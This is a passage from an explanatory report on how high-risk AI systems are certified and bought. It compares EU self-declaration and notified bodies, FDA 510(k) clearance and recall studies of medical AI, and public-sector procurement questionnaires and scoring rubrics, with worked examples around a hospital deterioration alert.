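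The weakness of the argument is that certifiers gain experience by assessing systems. If the rules send them no hiring or education software, they have little reason to recruit people who understand it. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but the Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Providers will not have to carry out internal control until December 2027, so evidence of how well it works will take years to accumulate.

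Certifiers argue that self-declaration already fails for ordinary products. Intertek (2023), a testing and certification company that sells the outside assessment it recommends, wrote that the EU market was "still full of non-compliant self-declared CE-marked products" and that their number seemed to be rising. It cited 2,117 alerts about dangerous products in 2022, of which 35% concerned chemicals and 25% injuries. Alerts are weak evidence of a trend, because their number also depends on how hard authorities look. Intertek mentions that the Commission launched a tool that year to find banned products still on sale online.

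The civil-society objection to self-declaration is more about people's rights than product safety. A rejected applicant does not see the technical documentation of the ranking software and may not know that it contains a mistake, while the provider has a financial interest in declaring the system compliant. Some buyers will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights themselves, but their assessment cannot replace evidence that only the provider holds. An outside assessor could examine that evidence for the applicants, but this would do little for them if the criteria were vague. ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning to press for clear requirements.

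### A self-certification in Graz

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried self-assessment on the facial emotion recognition system in RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. A webcam captures the viewer's face, and a model classifies it as angry, afraid, calm or surprised.

The researchers took their criteria from the AI assessment catalogue of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a detailed questionnaire covering six aspects of trustworthy AI. They had found shortcomings in the original software in an earlier assessment, but its developers no longer maintained it and the researchers could not correct the shortcomings themselves. For the new study they rebuilt the model to behave like the original, looked for faults, improved it and assessed it again. They covered only reliability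 and fairness because they lacked time.

The improved model had over 300,000 adjustable parameters, up from about 1,700. The researchers added a third collection of photographs and created altered copies of the images to imitate poor lighting, blur and head coverings. They also labelled each face by apparent gender, race and age group.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
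| Confidence in predictions | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (uncertainty) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy gap between women and men | No data | 3.56 points |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | No data | 7.85 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | No data | 45.61% |

The documents for the original model reported its accuracy, which looked acceptable. Only technical testing revealed how uncertain the model was. It gave its answer a probability of about 27%, when an even split among the four emotions would give each 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options of about 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4).

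The researchers treat the increase in confidence as a gain in reliability, but high confidence is useful only if it matches how often a model is right. The first model was right about twice as often as its confidence implied. If 78.7% is the average over all predictions, the second model is overconfident by about ten percentage points. In a hospital, an overconfident alert could be more dangerous than an underconfident one, because staff might act on its stated confidence.

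The 14-point gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because part of it may come from a change of images. The first figure was measured on validation images from two collections, and the second on a test set drawn from three, with half the calm faces removed.

The improved model passed for both reliability and fairness. Its accuracy was above the 60% minimum, and the researchers considered the gaps between women and men and between racial groups acceptable. It was wrong about most people aged 70 and over, but Autischer and colleagues could not find more training images of them and noted that they were not the installation's main audience. They wrote that this problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for a different use. Their reasoning may be reasonable for an art installation, but a commercial provider writes its own statement of intended purpose and could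 use the same reasoning to exclude an inconvenient group.

The study is good evidence that a structured self-assessment can improve a system when the assessors can test and change it. It is weaker evidence about what companies will do, because the researchers had no product to sell and published the faults they found. Their work was also not a conformity assessment under the AI Act, and Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard. Emotion recognition belongs to the biometric category, so while harmonised standards are missing, a provider of such a system would need a notified body to assess it.

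### How often CE-marked products fail

No failure rates exist for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act, because the rules for these systems do not yet apply. Surveys show how self-declaration and outside assessment have worked for physical products, but each survey has limits that depend partly on who organised it.

The certifiers' main evidence is a 2022 study by their trade association, the TIC Council. *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), a summary by the certification company Nemko, reports that the association randomly selected 120 electrical products from shops in seven EU countries. All had a CE mark but no sign of outside assessment. An independent laboratory found that 85 failed safety tests, 28 of them dangerously. This result is worrying for self-declaration, but the association did not test a comparable group of certified products, so the study does not show how much certification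 would have helped.

The European Commission funds joint product tests by national authorities through a programme called JACOP. In the 2024 round, 268 of 407 products failed. The products tested ranged from refrigerators and toys to dental implants, lifeboats and explosives, and included both products that manufacturers assess themselves and products that need a notified body. The 2025 round included tests of electronic products for hazardous substances, under rules that rely on the manufacturer's own declaration. *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances*, a Commission press release republished by Mediaconnect, reports that 91 of 173 failed, counting both laboratory results and faults in marking or documents.

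Products that need outside assessment also fail EU checks. EU law requires a notified body to examine the design of gas appliances, yet the European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports that 54 of 74 barbecues, camping cookers and stoves failed. Of these, 31 had performance problems and the rest had faulty markings or documents. CASP, another Commission programme, tested 131 helmets and visibility products, and 31% failed. Most of the products it tested also need assessment by a notified body.

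*Product safety baseline compliance research*, from the British government's product-safety regulator, OPSS, found 360 of 700 consumer products fully compliant. Products from shops did slightly better than those bought online. *Combatting Substandard PPE* (2026), from the safety-industry trade body BSIF, reports an overall failure rate of 82% for protective equipment, while 96% of products from BSIF's registered suppliers passed. This compares BSIF's registered suppliers with others, not self-declared products with certified ones, and BSIF has an interest in the result.

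| Survey | Who ran or funded it | Usual assessment | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical products (Nemko) | Certifiers' trade association | Self-declared | 71% |
| Electronics (Mediaconnect) | European Commission | Self-declared | 53% |
| Sixteen product types (JACOP) | European Commission | Mixed | 66% |
| Gas appliances (European Commission) | European Commission | Notified body | 73% |
| Helmets and visibility products (CASP) | European Commission | Mostly notified body | 31% |
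| Consumer products (OPSS) | UK regulator | Not separated | 49% |
| Protective equipment (BSIF) | Safety-industry trade body | Not separated | 82% |

The failure rates for the two kinds of assessment overlap, so the surveys do not show that outside assessment makes products more compliant. They also do not show that it is useless, because authorities often choose products they already suspect, and JACOP warns that its 2024 results do not represent the market. A missing address can count as a failure, just as a gas leak can. Authorities rated 37 of the 54 failed gas appliances as low risk and only five as high or serious risk. The surveys also do not establish whether the failed gas appliances and helmets had valid certificates. Some manufacturers may have skipped the notified body, and others may have changed the product after approval, as the French maker of PIP breast implants did when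 it switched to industrial silicone.

A fair comparison would run the same tests on random samples of self-declared and certified products of the same type. None of these surveys did so. Even that comparison would apply only partly to AI, because a factory can make a bad batch of a well-designed cooker, whereas every copy of one software version is the same. For the alert, the more likely problem is that the notified body assessed the version correctly but the hospital's patients differ from those in the provider's data. For the ranking software, there may have been no outside check, so the hospital has to ask the provider what it tested and on whom.

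## How the FDA clears medical AI

A maker of medical devices in the EU normally applies to a notified body. In the United States it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency that reviews the file and decides whether the product can go on sale. For most medical AI the decision is a clearance, which means the FDA considers the device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold. If the hospital's deterioration alert has a clearance, the provider has shown that it compares well with another product. The hospital still has to find out how good that product was and whether either suits its wards.

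### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a provider must submit. Most AI devices so far have been in Class II (moderate risk), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The shares in the table cover the 691 devices on the FDA's list in October 2023. They come from IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by a consultancy for life-science companies.

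| Route | Devices it is meant for | What the provider has to show | Share of AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | 96.7% |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the controls the FDA sets | 2.9% |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence about the device itself | 0.4% |

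A device that comes to market through the De Novo route can serve as the point of comparison for later applications through the 510(k) route, which is named after a section of US device law. The first provider of a new kind of alert therefore has to make the full case for it, and competitors can then use that alert as the comparison in their own 510(k) applications.

The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Of the listed devices, 42 were authorised in the two decades to 2015, 335 in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026. About three-quarters of all the devices on the list are for radiology.

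The list is incomplete because the FDA builds it by searching public summaries and classification codes for AI-related terms, and adds some devices long after it authorizes them. The October 2023 version had 691 devices, but the current version has 807 with decisions from the same period. A hospital that cannot find its alert on the list should ask the provider for the 510(k) number and use it to look up the clearance.

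### How a 510(k) works

The provider first chooses a predecessor, which US regulators call the predicate. It must be a legally marketed device with the same intended use. For the deterioration alert, the provider might choose an older score that also warns nurses about adults on general wards. The new product has to reach the level set by this predecessor.

The provider then compares the two devices. If they have the same technological characteristics, the comparison is fairly simple. If they differ, the provider has to show that the differences "do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness" (FDA wording, quoted by IntuitionLabs). Suppose the older score adds up points for abnormal vital signs, while the new alert uses a machine-learning model trained on health records. The provider would argue that the question is still whether the device identifies patients who are about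 to deteriorate, and that performance tests can answer it.

For evidence, the provider could then run the alert on stored records from past admissions, check its warnings against what happened to the patients, and compare the results with the predecessor's. It does not need to try the alert on new patients, because a 510(k) does not require prospective human testing.

The FDA's reviewers can put the file on hold and ask for more information. They usually decide within 90 days, not counting time on hold, but the median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance. If they find the device not substantially equivalent, the provider can gather better evidence or try another route.

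Reviewers find problems at this stage. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports on an April 2026 letter in which the FDA described all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. Reviewers had put every one of them on hold before clearing it, partly because of deficiencies in the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorised product of this kind. The FDA did not say how serious the deficiencies were, but a provider declaring its own product compliant might have missed them.

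After clearance, the provider has to report adverse events and run a quality system. Significant changes to the device generally need a new submission unless the FDA has agreed to them in advance under a predetermined change control plan.

### What "substantially equivalent" leaves open

Comparing each new product with its predecessor can hide a gradual decline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the FDA accepts any new alert whose AUROC is at most 0.02 below its predecessor's. If the first alert scores 0.80 and each provider compares its product with the most recent one, the fifth successor could score 0.70 even though each one passed its comparison. A good reviewer might notice the trend, but a hospital that reads only the latest clearance would not.

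A clearance also depends on the data in the file. If the provider tested the alert on records from three large teaching hospitals, the FDA can judge whether those records suit the intended use, but it does not test the alert at each hospital that later buys it. A clearance therefore does not rule out the kind of differences between sites that Edelson and colleagues found. The FDA also does not choose the hospital's alert threshold or check whether enough nurses are on duty to respond.

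Evidence that a device is accurate does not show whether it helps patients. IntuitionLabs cites a review of the FDA's summaries for 691 cleared devices, which found that only 1.6% cited data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. These figures probably understate the evidence, because the FDA cautions that its summaries leave out most of what providers may submit. Some products also don't need a randomised trial. For example, software that measures heart size can be compared with expert measurements on stored images. Such a comparison is not enough for software that issues alerts, because an alert helps a patient only if someone responds in time and the response works.

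### Accredited outside reviewers

A provider can ask a private organisation to carry out the first review of some 510(k)s. Congress created this programme in 1997 to speed up reviews, and the FDA accredits the organisations. High-risk devices, De Novo requests and life-sustaining devices are not eligible.

The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* describes a review process with up to four stages. The third-party organisation reviews the file, has the provider correct any deficiencies, and sends the file to the FDA with a recommendation. The FDA checks whether it has everything it needs for a decision. If it doesn't, it puts the file on hold while the organisation obtains the missing information. The FDA then makes the decision. An EU notified body has more authority because it issues the certificate itself.

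| Year to September | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with a final outcome | 77 | 67 | 50 |
| Outside reviewer recommended "equivalent" | 77 | 67 | 50 |
| FDA found equivalent | 64 | 60 | 46 |
| FDA found not equivalent | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Withdrawn, deleted or other | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| FDA requests for more information | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Average days from start to decision | 158 | 149 | 113 |

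The outside reviewers recommended clearance for all 194 files. The FDA ruled on equivalence in 175 of these cases and disagreed with the reviewers in five, or about 3%. This agreement is limited evidence of good reviewing, because the FDA judges mainly from the file the reviewer has prepared, and both could overlook the same flaw. The lack of negative recommendations is hard to interpret. Reviewers may have fixed weak files or persuaded providers to drop them before the FDA saw them, or they may be reluctant to recommend against clearance. To distinguish these explanations, the FDA could have its own staff review a random sample of files from the beginning without seeing the recommendations.

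The apparent gain in speed is also uncertain. At the end of the 2025 period, 17 of the year's 67 files still had no final outcome, and the slowest files will raise the average time when they are finished.

The programme is small, and two organisations handled 204 of the 212 files the FDA accepted over the three years. If either left, the programme could lose most of its capacity. In August 2021 the FDA withdrew the accreditation of another organisation, which had misrepresented who carried out its final reviews. The programme's figures do not separate AI from other devices, but IntuitionLabs cites data to 2023 in which outside reviewers handled only about 3% of AI submissions. A US hospital can therefore usually assume that the FDA's own staff did the whole review of a cleared alert.

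### What recalls reveal about cleared devices

Researchers have used recalls to study whether clearance lets weak products through. A recall means that someone found a problem serious enough to act on, though the provider may correct the product or change its instructions instead of taking it off the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. The researchers also read the FDA's summaries to see whether the provider had reported a prospective trial, a test on existing data or no clinical validation. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, with each recall counted once for every device it covered. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these recalls.

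Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Only about 3.4% of the 950 devices had a recall that early. The comparison with other devices is uncertain because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. About two in five of the AI devices that the FDA authorised up to the end of 2024 date from 2023 or 2024.

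Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their devices had 5.9 times the adjusted odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

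A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. At any given time, devices with no information on clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies. But the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference or a slightly lower rate.

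The studies used different methods on largely the same population of devices. Lee and colleagues modelled whether a device had any recall, while Ren and colleagues modelled the time until a recall, using a statistical technique that pulls weak associations towards zero. Because so few devices were recalled, these choices can change the result. Untested devices plausibly fail more often, but the size of the effect is unclear, and neither study can show that a trial would have prevented a particular recall.

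The second study also points to problems that a test on stored data would miss. Ren and colleagues estimated a recall rate 3.33 times as high for devices with reports of incorrect use, although the interval (0.97 to 10.71) also just included no difference. Incorrect use could occur in a hospital if nurses assumed a high score meant a doctor had already been called.

Recalls are also an incomplete measure of failure. If an alert misses patients on one ward and nobody compares its warnings with patients' outcomes, nobody will know there is a failure to report to the FDA. A low recall rate could mean that products are good or that hospitals rarely check them.

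### Software that needs no clearance

Many programs that hospital staff use every day are not medical devices under US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support, electronic patient records, general wellness, and the storage, transfer or display of certain data. Vendors can therefore sell a scheduling tool or a record system that the FDA has not reviewed.

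The Act also excludes some clinical decision support, which is software that helps professionals decide about a patient's care. To qualify, a product has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from devices such as monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's data or clinical guidelines.
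3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads a patient's medication list, warns of a dangerous interaction and shows the guideline behind the warning could meet all four criteria. A deterioration alert is harder to classify. It fails the first criterion if it analyses a continuous signal from a heart monitor, and the fourth if it displays only a score of 62, because a nurse cannot review the basis for the score. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* also warns that claims about time-critical use can bring software under FDA oversight. An alert that tells nurses to act within minutes would probably need clearance, but a daily list of patients with the reasons for concern might not.

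The provider initially decides whether its product is a device, much as a provider in the EU initially decides whether a listed system is high-risk. A hospital that finds no clearance for its alert should ask which criterion the provider relied on and why. It can check part of the answer by asking a nurse to explain a few alerts from what the screen displays.

The FDA's current interpretation of the criteria dates from 6 January 2026, when the agency replaced its 2022 guidance. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the older version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions without a clear basis in the statute and held back innovation. The FDA's commissioner said the new guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".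 Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much has changed. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the framework as intact, while Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page states that the agency's device policies still apply to software that meets the definition of a device, including products for patients or caregivers.

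Excluded software is also exempt from the FDA's requirements after sale. Device law does not require its providers to report adverse events, so its failures are unlikely to appear in the recall data. The recall studies cover only FDA-authorised products, so they provide no evidence on whether excluded software is safer.

The Medical Futurist reported that as of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, which produces text or images. Staff who use a chatbot to suggest diagnoses therefore cannot rely on an FDA clearance for that use. In March the FDA gave one generative AI product, a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, a "breakthrough" designation, which brings priority review but not authorisation. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on testing these devices with benchmarks and clinical confirmation before sale, then monitoring them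 in proportion to risk.

### More trials or faster access

Providers and critics want to change the 510(k) route for AI in opposite directions. In October 2025, the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of imaging software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The company described an "innovation gap" in radiology AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Manufacturers would have judged the risk of each device and decided what monitoring it needed after sale. This would have made the procedure similar to the EU's internal control.

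Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the idea, and the FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a fault. When software flags a screening mammogram, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell whether it is right. The FDA also argued that one clearance does not show that a manufacturer can develop the next product well. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) log lists a further Federal Register notice on exempting these devices, dated 16 September, so a hospital buying radiology software should check the current position.

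Critics of the 510(k) route want more evidence. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective evaluation before clearance or letting clearances lapse if the provider does not produce confirmatory data. In a news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025), Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, urged regulators to require proper human studies first or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work".

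The main objection is that trials take time, and patients lose if a useful device arrives late. How strong this objection is depends on what the trial has to show. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2.0% of ward patients die and that a good alert would reduce this to 1.8%. For a trial with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

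n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. This gives about 73,000 patients in each group, and more if the trial assigns whole wards instead of individual patients. Few providers could afford that for every product, and the software might be out of date by the end.

A prospective test of accuracy is much smaller. If the alert catches 80% of patients who deteriorate, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes about 246 such patients (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05²). If 5% of patients deteriorate, the test needs about 4,900 admissions, which a large hospital might have in a few months. The alert could run during the test without showing its warnings to nurses. The test would show how well the alert works on new patients with live data, though it would not prove that the alert saves lives. The case against requiring trials is therefore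 much stronger for patient outcomes than for accuracy.

A clearance that expires would let hospitals use a product while the provider collects evidence. But the provider might never produce that evidence, or a hospital might rebuild its routines around an alert that it then has to switch off. The regulator would also have to track performance after sale, and people disagree about whether the FDA has enough power to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has ordered the FDA to identify any changes in the law it needs to oversee AI devices in use, while some stakeholders maintain that its existing powers are adequate. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* advises health-care leaders to pay closer attention to validation themselves.

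## How a buyer assesses a system with a rubric

A hospital that wants to check the deterioration alert for itself has to decide what to look for, how much evidence is enough and which faults would rule the product out. A rubric records these decisions before anyone sees a demonstration. Staff can then compare rival products on the same terms, and managers can see later why the hospital chose the product it did.

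### The procedure

Most of the work comes before and after the scoring. The table's last column shows how much each step depends on what the provider tells the hospital.

| Step | What the hospital does | Reliance on the provider's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the use | Names the wards, the patients and the staff who will answer alerts | Little |
| 2. Set criteria | Writes the requirements, their weights and the evidence for each level | None |
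| 3. Collect answers | Sends questions and asks for documents | Complete |
| 4. Test | Runs the alert on its own records | None, if hospital staff run the test |
| 5. Score | Gives each criterion a level | Depends on the evidence |
| 6. Decide | Compares the scores with limits set in step 2 | Same as for scoring |
| 7. Write the contract | Turns claims and test results into obligations | Little |
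| 8. Review | Repeats the test on a set date or after a change | Some, because the provider has to report changes |

No department can do the first two steps alone. Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask*, a guide for public buyers, suggests working out who can best answer each question, such as IT staff, lawyers, data analysts or people who represent the users. For the alert, nurses know how many warnings they can answer in a shift, and IT staff know how quickly laboratory results reach the patient's record.

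Suppose they agree that the alert may flag at most 20% of admissions and must catch at least 70% of those in which the patient deteriorates (both limits are invented for this example). At the seven campuses that Edelson and colleagues studied, Epic's score would have flagged too many admissions at a threshold of 41 and missed too many deteriorating patients at 54. A threshold between the two might meet both limits, so the hospital would know to test that range.

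The hospital then decides what evidence it will accept that the alert meets this requirement. A simple scale could look like this:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0% | No figures, or a sound test that the alert failed |
| 25% | A figure from the provider that meets the limits, with no details of the test |
| 50% | A provider's test report that gives the hospitals, dates and threshold |
| 75% | An independent study at similar hospitals |
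| 100% | The hospital's own test on its own records |

Every level above zero requires results within the limits. Otherwise, a provider could earn a high level by reporting poor results in detail.

In step 3, the hospital can make the answers easier to check by asking for evidence with each one. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), which the ACLU uses for its own purchases, the provider ticks yes, no or not applicable, then states the supporting evidence. GovRAMP, a US organisation that works on cloud security for government, suggests requesting documents that providers may already have, such as a model card (a short description of a model and its test results) or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Reusing these documents saves both sides time, but the model card is still the provider's own account, and the certificate does not cover the product.

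Step 4, local validation, is the hospital's main chance to rely on its own evidence instead of the provider's claims. If the provider runs the test and sends a summary, the hospital just has another claim to check. A small hospital may not have the records or staff to run the test itself.

### Four instruments for public buyers

Public bodies have already written questionnaires and rules for buying AI. They differ most in who answers the questions.

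The AI FactSheet comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments founded in 2023. The provider answers its 23 questions in free text. The coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* begins with the system's purpose, intended field and training data. Sacramento County, California, uses a version called *AI FactSheet*, which also covers current performance, how the buyer can monitor it, and whether the buyer can keep the current model when the provider releases an update. A hospital would want to know all of this, but the provider decides how much detail to give.

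Providers often disclose very little about their systems. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets for how much they disclosed, using a three-level rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Providers did best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 sheets earning the top score. On training data, 22 sheets earned the lowest score. One provider wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a way of measuring performance. Another provider reported 90% accuracy in internal testing, which a buyer cannot interpret without knowing what was in the test.

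The researchers also interviewed 19 people from providers and public agencies. Some providers feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records requests. Others had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation, not as the basis for a technical evaluation. For example, one provider wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. A buyer could ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system.

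The buyer answers the questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments must complete for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for these measures deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels bring stricter duties, for example on peer review and human involvement in decisions. The department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publishes the final result.

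Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd qualifies it for the deduction, which lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%. That puts it in Level II, where the department has different duties.

A bigger problem is that a department must choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a lower score means less credit, but on risk questions it makes a poorly understood system look safer. If the department did not know the answers behind 12 of its 95 risk points, and the lowest options scored zero, it would have 83 points (49%) and reach Level II without any mitigation. This is probably worse for purchased systems, because questions about data account for 55 of the 169 risk points and the provider may hold the answers. A hospital's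 rubric should instead treat an unknown answer as missing evidence.

An impact level also does not show whether a system works. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave 30 risk points and Level I to a system that helps manage a claims workload, so the department did not have to get a peer review or notify clients. Level I means that little was at stake in the system's decisions, but the system could still have been inaccurate.

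The buyer also carries out the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers to do this before they first use most kinds of listed high-risk system. The buyer describes how it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what the buyer will do if something goes wrong. It then notifies the market surveillance authority. The assessment has no score or pass mark. A public hospital will need an assessment for its applicant-ranking software once the rules apply in December 2027, but normally not for the alert, which is high-risk because it is a medical device.

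The European Union's July 2026 amendment requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire for these assessments. Buyers may also refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already meets an obligation. This avoids duplicate work, but a hospital that copied too freely could miss harms its data protection staff had not considered. The hospital also depends on the provider's instructions to learn the system's known risks.

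In the United States, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applies to large language models that federal agencies buy, including those built into other software. (OMB is the White House's Office of Management and Budget.) The memo would cover a chatbot that summarises notes in a veterans' hospital, but not a deterioration alert that works on vital signs. It requires agencies to check for two principles, truthful answers and ideological neutrality. They must request four things from the provider:

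- an acceptable-use policy
- a card summarising the model, system or data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data like model weights. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It builds on two memos from April 2025, which replaced the previous administration's guidance on buying AI (Department of Energy, 2026). National security systems are exempt, but the Pentagon issued its own guidance in October to support the same principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

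Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting providers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems fair, since an agency can meet the minimum by collecting documents the developer wrote, without running a test. OMB tells agencies to add the new requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend.

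| Instrument | Who answers | Main subject | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet | Provider | The system and its development | No score, so each buyer judges the answers |
| Canadian assessment | Buyer | Risks of the use and measures against them | An impact level that sets the buyer's duties |
| EU rights assessment | Buyer | Possible harm to people's rights | Notice to an authority, with no score |
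| OMB memo | Provider | Truthfulness and neutrality of language models | Possible loss of the contract for noncompliance |

None of the four sets a minimum accuracy. A hospital could use the FactSheet to collect answers and the Canadian questions to think through the risks, but it would still need its own criteria for deciding whether to buy.

### Weights and minimums

Many rubrics combine the levels into one score:

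S = w₁l₁ + w₂l₂ + … + wₙlₙ

Here *l* is the level a system reaches on each criterion and *w* is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the hospital compares two alerts and accepts any that scores at least 70%. The weights and levels in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 25% | 75% |
| Security and privacy | 0.20 | 100% | 75% |
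| Fit with the record system | 0.20 | 100% | 75% |
| Training and support | 0.15 | 100% | 75% |
| Documentation | 0.15 | 100% | 75% |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **77.5%** | **75%** |

Alert A passes and scores higher than alert B because of its good documentation and support, although the only evidence of its accuracy is an unexplained figure from the provider. With these weights, an alert that failed its accuracy test outright could still score 70% and pass.

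Changing the pass mark doesn't help, because any mark high enough to reject A would also reject B. The hospital could instead give accuracy a larger weight. If an alert scores 25% on accuracy and 100% on everything else, its total is 1 − 0.75*w*, where *w* is the weight of accuracy. This falls below 70% only when *w* is more than 0.4. At most two criteria can have a weight that large, so this method fails if the hospital considers three or more criteria essential.

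A better solution is to set a minimum for each essential criterion. The hospital accepts a system only if its total is at least 70% and it reaches every minimum. With a minimum of 50% for accuracy, alert A fails and alert B passes. For a product that affects patients' safety, the hospital could set the minimum at 100%. On the scale above, it would then have to test the alert on its own records before buying.

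The hospital should set only a few minimums, because a good system with a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent minimums has only a 43% chance of passing them all (0.9⁸). It should set them before reading any offers, because staff who already prefer a product may be tempted to lower a limit that it fails. Checking the minimums first also saves work, since staff don't have to score the documentation of an alert that misses too many patients.

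### Agreement between assessors

A rubric is of little use if the verdict depends on who fills it in. Two assessors can read the same test report and disagree about whether the hospitals in it are similar to their own. On the scale above, one could give 50% and the other 75%.

The simplest check is how often two assessors agree, but this can be misleading if they pass most systems. Suppose they independently assess the same 100 systems:

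| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **First assessor fails** | 10 | 10 |

Each assessor passes 80 systems, and they agree on 80. But if each had passed 80% at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because both would pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

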